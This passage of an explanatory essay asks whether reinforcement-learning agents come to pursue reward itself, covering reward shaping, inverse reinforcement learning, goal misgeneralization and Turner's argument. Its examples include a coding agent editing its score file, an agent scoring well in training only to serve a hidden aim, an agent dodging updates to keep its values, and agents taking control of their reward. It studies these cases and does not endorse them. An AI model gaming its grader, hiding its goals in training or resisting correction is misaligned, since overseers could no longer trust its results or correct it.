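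Byrnes, commenting on the same post, thinks this matters less in practice than it seems to. Given the laws of physics, a preference for never using one's little finger is technically equivalent to some preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. But nobody could measure or compute such a thing, and as far as anyone can tell, there are many ways to reach the same result in the real world. For example, an agent that cared about what a ledger contains in 2050 could do as it liked for decades and then hack into the ledger. If the ledger cannot be altered, Byrnes would rather say that the agent has preferences about how things happen, and that the ledger is a way of implementing them.

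Wentworth replied to the first reader that the theorem requires no list of things people care about, only a distinction between what is near the agent and what is far away. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant things. The reader granted that long-range planners are more worrying, but still saw a large gap between having preferences about the future and relentlessly optimizing for some particular resource.

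Both sides can be right. Wentworth describes what follows if a system steers toward distant outcomes, and the reader was asking for a reason to think that a given system does. The theorem doesn't establish that a system's utility is over distant outcomes, so that premise needs separate support.

### Whether training supplies the premise

Yudkowsky has argued, in a comment on Shah's essay, that reinforcement learning leads agents to care about outcomes. If rewards depend on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score poorly, so training would remove any overwhelming preference for particular histories. Byrnes replied that this is a perfectly good argument, but one that has to be added to the coherence argument. Someone has to show that an agent cares about outcomes before using coherence to predict its behavior, and the way developers train the agent is one place to look for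 evidence.

The coding agent's training does look like evidence of this kind, since its grader checks only the finished code. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers selects for success at achieving results, and expects systems to become more ruthless as developers do more of it. But language models get most of their abilities earlier in training, when they learn to predict human text and pick up human ways of acting without being graded on outcomes. In an example with invented numbers, Byrnes supposes that an untrained network might produce a hard mathematical proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitating human text raises that to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and training on checkable answers to 30 percent. Measured in factors of ten, nearly all of the improvement comes from imitation.

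Grading the result also influences the agent's path less than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. In the three-state folder, an agent that rewrites the function nine times gets the same final value as one that writes it once. Training would discourage the extra rewrites only if steps were penalized or the agent could run out of time.

An agent may also care about both outcomes and other things. People do, and Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips will eventually exist and whether humans remain in control. The second criterion can't be turned into a ranking of final states, because an AI could take control away from people and hand it back before the end. Such an agent would make fewer paperclips than one that wanted nothing else, but it could still plan, invent things and correct its own mistakes. Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful future systems to act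 on preferences about the distant future, but it is an open question whether those will be their only preferences.

If training on results does produce a coding agent that cares only about how each task ends, that would rule out Shah's twitching robot and the agent that leaves every folder as it found it. It would still allow the agent that always goes to C, because an edited score is also a final state.

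## Does perfect behavior in training show which goal a system has?

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that in every situation the coding agent meets during training, no available action would earn more reward than the one it takes. Reward still need not be its goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. If several reward functions would make the same behavior optimal, an observer can't tell which of them the agent has. A perfectly trained agent could likewise have any of them as its goal.

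Perfect behavior in training is always consistent with several goals. A reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal, including the one that training produced. Shah's reward function, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, also fits. Neither looks like a goal anyone would worry about, but less contrived goals fit too.

### Reward shaping

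Developers sometimes add bonuses for progress to a reward so that an agent learns faster, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong. In the 1990s, researchers gave an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle a bonus for progress toward its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The best policy stays the same if the new reward is

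$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, says how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay.

In a two-state example, the coding agent's function is either broken or working, and at each step the agent can leave it alone or switch it to the other state. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends with a working function. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 for the broken state and 10 for the working state.

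| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken function | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Leave a working function alone | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Break a working function | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Leave a broken function alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, an agent that starts with a broken function earns the most by repairing it and then leaving it alone, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under the shaped reward, the same policy also earns 10, all of it from the repair. If the function works at the start, leaving it alone earns 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, while breaking and repairing it forever earns about 4.7 and −5.3 respectively. Shaping lowers both totals by 10, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking is preserved in general because the potentials of all later states cancel out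 in the sum of rewards, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

Without the fine for breaking the function, the agent would break it to earn the 10 points for repairing it again, much like the agent on the bicycle. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, adding a difference of potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

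The two rewards in the table sound like different goals. One agent likes working code, and the other likes repairing code and hates breaking it. But the agents behave identically, and would in any other environment with the same states and discount factor. Even a record of the whole learning process might not distinguish them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning from a shaped reward makes the same updates as one that learns from the original reward but starts with different estimates of each action's value. If all rival goals were equivalent in this way, we could ignore the difference between them.

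### Differences that appear only outside training

Most rivals are not like this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies in a given environment unchanged. The table applies this classification to the coding agent.

| Change to the reward | Example | Can it change behavior in a new environment? |
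|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | A pass is worth 100 instead of 1 | No |
| Add a difference of potentials | The repair bonus and the fine above | No |
| Move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | The code goes to one of two test machines at random, and a pass is worth 2 on one and 0 on the other instead of 1 on both | Yes, if the odds change |
| Change how bad the inferior options are | A working function is best, but a broken one now beats an honest report | Yes, if the agent can't write a working function |
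| Change the reward for anything the agent can't reach | Editing the score is worth 100 | Yes, if the agent can reach the file |

The last row can cause problems even when training and deployment look much alike. Suppose the agent can try to edit the score file during training, but always fails because the file is locked. The same behavior is then optimal throughout training whether the agent's goal assigns 100 or −100 to a successful edit. When the file is unlocked after deployment, an agent with the first goal edits it and an agent with the second does not. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Among the reward functions that agree on each action's average reward in training, there is one that gives any average rewards we choose to the actions whose effects change in deployment. The proof requires that reward can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself.

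Skalse and colleagues also considered an observer who knows, beyond the agent's behavior, its preference between any two lotteries over complete runs that could occur in training. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from this kind of information. It determines the reward up to rescaling, a restricted kind of shaping, and arbitrary changes to rewards for anything the agent can't reach. So even complete, coherent preferences over everything possible in training don't determine what the agent wants when new outcomes become possible. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for continuous states and actions. In one fixed environment, observers can identify a reward only up to shaping and changes to parts of the environment that the agent never visits.

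### Goals and ways of planning

All of this assumes that the agent chooses well by the standards of its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were interested in how a machine could learn what people want even though people often act irrationally, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a pair, consisting of a reward function R and a planner p that turns reward functions into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that gets from one to the other, so behavior alone doesn't exclude any goal. For example, each of these pairs produces the coding agent's policy exactly:

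- a planner that always returns this policy, whatever the reward function, and a reward function that is 0 everywhere;
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does;
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs are no more complicated than the natural explanation, so they can't be rejected on those grounds. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the agent's behavior must contain roughly enough information to reproduce the policy, and each pair in the list needs only a few more lines of code. Reversing both the planner and the goal also takes very little code. An agent that skillfully tries to pass tests is therefore about as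 simple to describe as one that has the goal of making the tests fail and always chooses the worst option for that goal. Watching the agent in more environments need not help, because the same constructions work for a policy that covers all of them.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about how the agent plans. For a trained system, it seems reasonable to assume that if it plans at all, it plans to achieve its goal and not to thwart it. The first pair in the list is harder to dismiss, because a planner that returns the same policy whatever the goal fairly describes an agent that acts from habit, which is what critics of the reward claim expect training to produce. Levine also notes that the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. An agent that edits the score file may want a high score, or it may mistakenly believe that the edit will fix the code. Researchers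 can also examine a trained network's internals and training history, and the theorem doesn't establish how much they could learn that way.

### How varied environments narrow the candidates

If we assume that the agent acts optimally, observers can learn a lot about its goal by changing its environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be somewhat rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't make the trip to x longer. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

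Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter can recover the agent's reward function almost completely under these conditions:

- The reward depends only on which state the agent is in, and it isn't the same in every state.
- The agent has the same reward function in every environment and always acts optimally.
- The experimenter can set the probabilities of moving from one state to another however they like.

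First the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair. This halves the number of candidates for the best state, and repeating it leaves one. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then uses gambles between the best and worst states to find the values of the others, as in the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. For 1,000 states and a tolerance of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the experimenter needs about 27 environments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to place all the others.

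A reward that depends only on the current state can't include a bonus for moving between two particular states, which rules out shaping. The remaining ambiguity is in the choice of units and zero point, which never affects behavior. Experiments also can't prove that the agent isn't indifferent to everything and acting this way by chance.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also tested grids of 100 squares where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on the square whose value it estimated least accurately.

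Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a related result for agents that randomize, choosing better actions more often but every action sometimes. If such an agent follows policy π, its reward function must have the form

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here T gives the probability of each next state, λ measures how strongly the agent randomizes, and v is the value of being in each state. In a single environment, v can be any function. The folder from the previous section has three states with three actions in each, so there are nine unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they give two independent numbers per state, or six in total. This leaves three free numbers, one value of v for each state.

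A second environment helps because it changes T. A wrong v that accounts for the agent's behavior in the first environment will usually imply a reward function that conflicts with what the agent does in the second. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward function up to a constant. They assume the observer knows λ and the agent randomizes in this way.

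Which environments the experimenter uses can matter more than how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that contain the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first because the second layout never forces the relevant choice.

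These theorems are about observers, but they also apply to training. If the training environments were varied enough to satisfy the theorems' conditions, and the agent acted optimally for the reward in all of them, then no competent agent with a substantially different goal could have behaved the same way.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization experiments show what can happen when the training environments don't vary in the right way. The best-known ones are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorize them, but the coin was always at the far right.

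After the agent learned to play well, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

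Next the researchers varied the share of training levels that had randomly placed coins. A share of just 2 percent greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level went for coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

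- After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a mouse went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- After training to reach a yellow line, an agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line chose the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

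The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but its two trained parts learned two other goals. Like many reinforcement learning systems, it had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned to value the wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor walked straight through it in all 114 trials, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

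These results refute the claim that an agent trained successfully on a reward always pursues it, but they don't show how often agents pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues say that a rival goal has to match the reward in training and differ from it later, but that this isn't enough. Whether an agent learns the rival goal also depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to find some solutions before others that fit equally well. They expect agents to favor goals that involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, as keys did compared with chests.

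Even for the agents that learned to chase the coin, the experiment can't show whether their goal was coins or points, because the coin was worth 10 points in every level. Tests on language models have since tried to distinguish such goals.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

In the several years since the experiments above, researchers have made progress on preventing and predicting such failures. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from the fact that training is never perfect and in practice stops at a policy that is close to the best. If training were perfect, even one level in a billion with the coin in an unusual place would rule out an agent that only moves right, because that agent would score slightly below the maximum.

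Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal earns little of the true reward there. Suppose total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the rival goal then loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, it may produce this agent, which could fail in most levels after deployment. In general, they proved that ordinary training can produce such an agent whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall.

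Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its reward and the reward the best policy for that level would get. In theory, an adversary picks the mix of levels that gives the current agent the highest regret, and training tries to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. An agent that only goes right would then face only levels where going right fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of optimal after deployment, for any mix of the available levels.

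Researchers tested regret-based training methods on games much like those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse moves through a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded with less. The most flexible method also edits existing levels to make new ones. When the researchers gave it exact regret values, it worked well in all three games at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

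The practical methods fall short of the theorem. A method that only replays levels it has encountered can't use distinguishing levels it never encounters. Regret is also hard to estimate when nobody knows the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, the flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on estimates. Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, where a developer is most likely to have made a mistake.

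### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue in new situations. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

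Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were right 90 percent of the time for pairs they hadn't used to fit the scores. So the agents were fairly coherent outside training, but the reward in the last round didn't determine what they preferred. Shape tended to affect their choices more than color did, and they kept some of the preferences they had learned in the first round.

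In Brown and Young's model, an old goal can survive training on a new one. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the current target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and, for simplicity, that the agent learns about all features equally fast. Training on a red cross brings red and cross to 2 each. Then the target changes to a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds 1 to black and 1 to cross. Now the black cross is worth 4, but the red cross is worth 2 + 3 = 5. The agent reliably goes to a black cross when there is nothing else, as its training requires, but it prefers a red cross when both are available.

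The full model also estimates how quickly agents learn about each feature. After Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds. Levine writes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. The model is such a theory for a very small domain, in which all the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm and all the environments were mazes.

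### What training would have to contain

Let OPT(E, R) be the set of policies that are optimal for the reward R in environment E. An agent with a rival goal G can get through perfect training if, in every training environment, some policy belongs to both OPT(E, R) and OPT(E, G). To eliminate G, training must include an environment where no policy is optimal for both. Since real training is imperfect, agents that pursue G must also lose more reward in such environments than the training process tolerates. For reward to be the only goal left, these conditions must hold for every rival goal, including those nobody has thought of.

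For the coding agent, training can distinguish the goal of reward from the goal of working code only on tasks where bad code scores higher than good code, for example because a test is faulty or the agent can edit the score file. The training algorithm must also use those scores, so that it favors agents that exploit the flaw. Developers who want working code have good reason to remove such tasks, and the more of them they remove, the less training favors reward over working code.

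To separate reward from passed tests, developers need tasks where the agent can get a high score without passing any tests. The agent might still want either the number in the score file or the number the algorithm uses to update it. If the two always match, training can't favor one over the other. Developers could separate them by sometimes letting the file show a 1 while the algorithm uses a 0. An agent that still did well on the number used for updates would be tracking that number, which typically doesn't exist after deployment.

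Training in more varied environments may do nothing to eliminate an agent that seeks high scores for the sake of a distant aim. This motivation is one of several that can tie for the highest reward in language model training. As long as such an agent knows it is in training, it will choose the action that scores best in each new environment, just as a reward-seeker would. To expose it, developers would need a training environment that it mistakes for deployment and in which pursuing its aim lowers its reward.

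## What does a reward do to a system during training?

In practice, developers start with one network and change it slightly after each batch of attempts, whereas earlier sections treated training as a filter that removes agents that lose reward. The goal the network ends up with may depend on what those changes strengthen.

Many developers make the changes with a policy-gradient algorithm, such as REINFORCE or PPO. The system attempts a task, the grader returns a reward, and the algorithm moves the system's parameters θ in the direction

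$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

J is the expected reward, and R(τ) is the total reward of a run τ. At step t of the run, the system observes s_t and takes action a_t. The term after the summation sign is the change to the parameters that would make that action more likely. The algorithm computes this change for every action in a run, multiplies it by the run's reward and averages over many runs.

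### One update by hand

Suppose the coding agent makes a single decision. It can repair a failing function, which earns a reward of 1, or submit it as it is, which earns 0. Its policy has one parameter θ, and it repairs the function with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5, and the gradient of log π is 0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for submitting.

- If the agent repairs the function, the update is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
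- If it submits the function, the update is 0 × (−0.5) = 0.

Each outcome happens half the time, so the expected gradient is 0.25. A step of size 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.25, which raises the probability of a repair to 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 0.56.

The reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier. If we change the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, the agent never gets a positive reward, but the expected gradient is still 0.25. It is also 0.25 with rewards of 11 and 10. We might describe the first scheme as praise, the second as punishment and the third as high praise for every action, but all three change the agent in the same way on average.

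The agent doesn't have to observe the reward either. The grader can compute it on another machine after the run has ended, and the update will be the same. Sam Ringer makes this point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none of them ever got a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is a closer comparison than the common one of teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits.

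### Turner's argument

The alignment researcher Alex Turner used this mechanism to make the best-known case against the reward claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition is broader than that of a reward-seeker because it concerns only behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward at all.

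Turner makes two claims:

- Deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal intrinsically and above everything else.
- A reward function is not a kind of utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are, while a reward changes the network that produced the behavior.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Later, the robot becomes smart enough to understand that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would want to, because its training has strengthened computations about trash rather than about getting updated.

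A robot that wants trash put away also has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would cause an update that makes the robot more inclined to press the button again and less inclined to deal with trash. The robot can foresee this and will avoid it, much as someone who loves their family might refuse a highly addictive drug.

If an early version of the robot put trash away *because* this leads to reward, the updates would strengthen that motive. Turner argued in 2022 that there is no better reason to expect this motive than to expect a robot trained in a room with blue walls to put trash away because it wants to be near blue walls, which nobody expects. Turner did expect reward to become a secondary, weaker value in generally intelligent agents.

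### Exploration and the convergence theorems

Researchers have proved that many reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. These results seem to contradict Turner, because an agent that could press its own reward button would find that doing so is optimal.

Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbors. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the coding agent can earn 1 per step forever by writing working code, for a total value of 10. A reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. After enough updates, this value spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent heads for the distant reward. Turner points out that if people learned this way, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would cross the world to get it.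 People don't, because nobody updates on the consequences of every possible action, and a robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself.

Policy-gradient theorems also depend on exploration. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that if an agent chooses repeatedly from a finite set of actions, no two of which have the same average reward, the probability that it chooses the best one approaches 1. In the proof, updates shrink as an action becomes nearly certain, so the probability of choosing a different action at attempt t falls no faster than 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries other actions infinitely often. Some faster methods lack this property and can get stuck on an inferior action forever.

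A real training run is finite. Suppose editing the score file would earn the coding agent a reward of 100, but its policy gives this action a probability of one in a billion. The chance that it makes the edit at least once in a million attempts is about 0.1 percent. If it never does, no update is based on that reward. Oliver Sourbut noted in the comments on Turner's essay that training can then strengthen the action only as a side effect of strengthening similar ones. For example, an agent that learns to edit configuration files may become more likely to edit the score file too.

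The guarantee also weakens when actions share parameters, as they do in any neural network. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies policies that score each action by a weighted sum of its features. A key condition for reaching the best action is that some choice of weights ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards.

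Turner is therefore right that the theorems don't show that a trained agent will seize its reward button. Even where they apply, they guarantee only optimal behavior in training, which is compatible with many goals.

An agent that explores little can still find unintended rewards, though, because its behavior changes as it learns. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) added unintended sources of reward to three simulated robot tasks. In one, a running robot got a bonus when the front of its body was low and its speed was high, as if a sensor had failed. Random movement was unlikely to trigger any of the unintended rewards, but the standard learning algorithm still found and exploited them, and performance on the real tasks suffered. As a robot learns to run faster, it presumably gets closer to the speed that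 triggers the bonus.

### Would an agent avoid the updates?

Turner suggested in the comments that an agent might limit its own exploration. Suppose training has made an agent want raspberries, which earned a reward of 1, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry that would earn 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry will make it want blueberries, it may stay out of the maze. It then never gets that reward, so training doesn't change its goal.

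The commenter Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. An agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and Cannell expected any sensible planning agent to go for the blueberry. Steven Byrnes agreed with Turner that avoidance is possible, since people refuse drugs they expect to enjoy. Cannell's objection assumes the agent chooses actions by their predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

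Opryshko and colleagues built an agent that does what Turner describes. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent simulates further training briefly, once with the experience and once without it. It then scores both policies by its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it leads to a lower score. In one test, the agent's real task was to move a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gave a spurious reward of 5. Standard learners kept returning to that cell, pushing the box the wrong way, while the modified agent kept moving the box up. Across all seven tasks, the modified agent performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

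The experiment shows that an agent can protect its current values from a reward it encounters, but the researchers had to write the safeguard into the algorithm and first train the agent on data without the spurious rewards. The ordinary learners did not protect their values. They weren't sophisticated enough to foresee their own updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smarter agent would develop the safeguard on its own.

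### What pretraining changes

Turner's robot starts with an untrained network, whereas a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. In a note added to the essay in 2025, Turner wrote that the 2022 reply had missed that pretraining allows thoughts about reward to occur early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to turn a model into a reward optimizer, but now considers it more likely and regards it as an empirical question.

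A small calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the coding agent begins some attempts by working out what the grader will check, and that these attempts pass 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass 60 percent of the time. If it does this with probability π, and one parameter controls π as before, the expected gradient is

$$\pi(1-\pi)(0.9-0.6).$$

When π is 1 percent, this is about 0.003. With steps of size 1, the agent will think about the grader in half its attempts after about 360 steps. If π starts at one in a million, reaching half takes more than three million steps. So a habit that is uncommon after pretraining can spread quickly, but one that almost never occurs may not spread at all before training ends.

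Because of the last factor in the formula, the expected gradient would be zero if thinking about the grader didn't improve the pass rate. A single successful attempt strengthens everything the model did in it, including useless remarks. But a successful attempt without those remarks makes them less likely, and over many attempts the two effects cancel out. Training therefore reinforces thoughts about reward only if they lead to more reward than the thoughts they replace.

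### Does thinking about reward earn more of it?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that training usually does produce a system that seeks reward. If a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore expects gradient descent to find the reward-seeking policy over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

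Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Nearly every task has a small gap between a good answer and a highly rated one, so the model doesn't need to find a reward button by chance.

This is a serious objection to Turner's first claim. Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward may not be decisive, since other parts of training, such as regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters small or simple), can favor a different policy. But the outcome then depends on the size of several competing effects, which Turner's argument gives no way to estimate. For the coding agent, the outcome depends largely on how often its tests fail to match the task.

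Wei Dai described another way the motive could arise, in which the developers also give the agent its reward as an input. A curious agent will notice that this number is correlated with its behavior and may consider trying to increase it. Even if it usually decides not to, training would make it more likely to try. Quintin Pope objected that the training algorithm can't look ahead like this and has nothing to strengthen if the agent never tries. The commenter Vaniver replied that if the network already has some tendency to aim at the number, the gradient will increase that tendency. The calculation above supports both Pope and Vaniver, because the tendency grows if acting on it increases reward, but at a rate proportional to how often it already occurs.

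### Systems that learn to pursue reward

Turner later restricted the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free algorithm adjusts behavior directly, without learning to predict the consequences of actions. In the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that the claim can fail even for these methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself learns from reward.

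Suppose we train a simple network to choose between two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. The network has no inputs and always pulls the same lever once training is over. If the left lever paid in training and we then swap the payouts, it keeps pulling left. We then train a second network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input, and we swap the payouts many times during its training. If we swap them again after training, this network switches levers after perhaps five pulls without a reward, although its parameters are fixed. The same algorithm trained both networks, but only the second network's behavior follows reward after training.

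The second network had to observe its reward to learn this. A coding agent often observes something close to its reward, since it can run tests and read the results.

### Agents that plan with predicted reward

Some systems represent reward because their programmers designed them that way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learned these games without access to their rules. Before each move, it imagines sequences of actions. For each imagined step, a network predicts the immediate reward r, and at the end of the sequence it predicts the value v of everything that would follow. A sequence of l steps gets the score

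$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{\,l-1}r_l+\gamma^{\,l}v.$$

MuZero ran 800 such simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and it favored moves that led to high scores. So, unlike with a simple policy, some part of MuZero needs to represent reward.

Seth Herd, who studied human decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in *when is reward ever the optimization target* that the systems to worry about are agents that pick the actions with the highest estimated sum of future rewards. If such an agent's estimates are fairly accurate, it optimizes for reward. Herd thinks people do this too, but badly. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion about an idealized agent that learns its goal from the rewards it observes. If people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with some state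 of the world, the agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent, rather than to bring about that state. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

Byrnes disagrees about planning agents in general. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that such an agent can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan it is considering. It has to rely on a prediction learned from experience, which may attach value to things other than the reward signal. Suppose the coding agent plans in this way and never edited the score file in training. If its reward model learned that working code predicts reward, it predicts no reward for the edit. If it learned instead that a 1 in the file predicts reward, it predicts a reward of 1. Which goal the system learned therefore depends on what its reward model learned.

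Byrnes also gives a reason why the first good predictor of reward might remain the one the agent values. Learning algorithms of this kind update their predictions only when a reward differs from the predicted one. Suppose the agent has learned that passing tests is worth 1 and later discovers that a 1 also appears in a file. The reward is already fully predicted, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the file acquires no value. If the agent had known about both from the start and learned about them equally fast, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5. Pretraining makes this second case more likely, because a language model can have the concept of a score before it earns its first reward.

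Byrnes therefore expects planning agents to want reward to some degree, other things being equal, but not to care only about reward. This could change if the agent keeps learning after it first edits the file. Its reward model would then be trained on the result, and the edit would start to look attractive to the agent.

### Which parts of the argument depend on the algorithm

Systems differ in what happens to the reward and in what determines their choices once training is over.

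| Type of system | What the reward does in training | What determines the system's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy gradient | Multiplies the update to the policy | The learned policy |
| Actor and critic | Also trains the critic to predict future reward | The learned policy, which often shares parameters with the critic |
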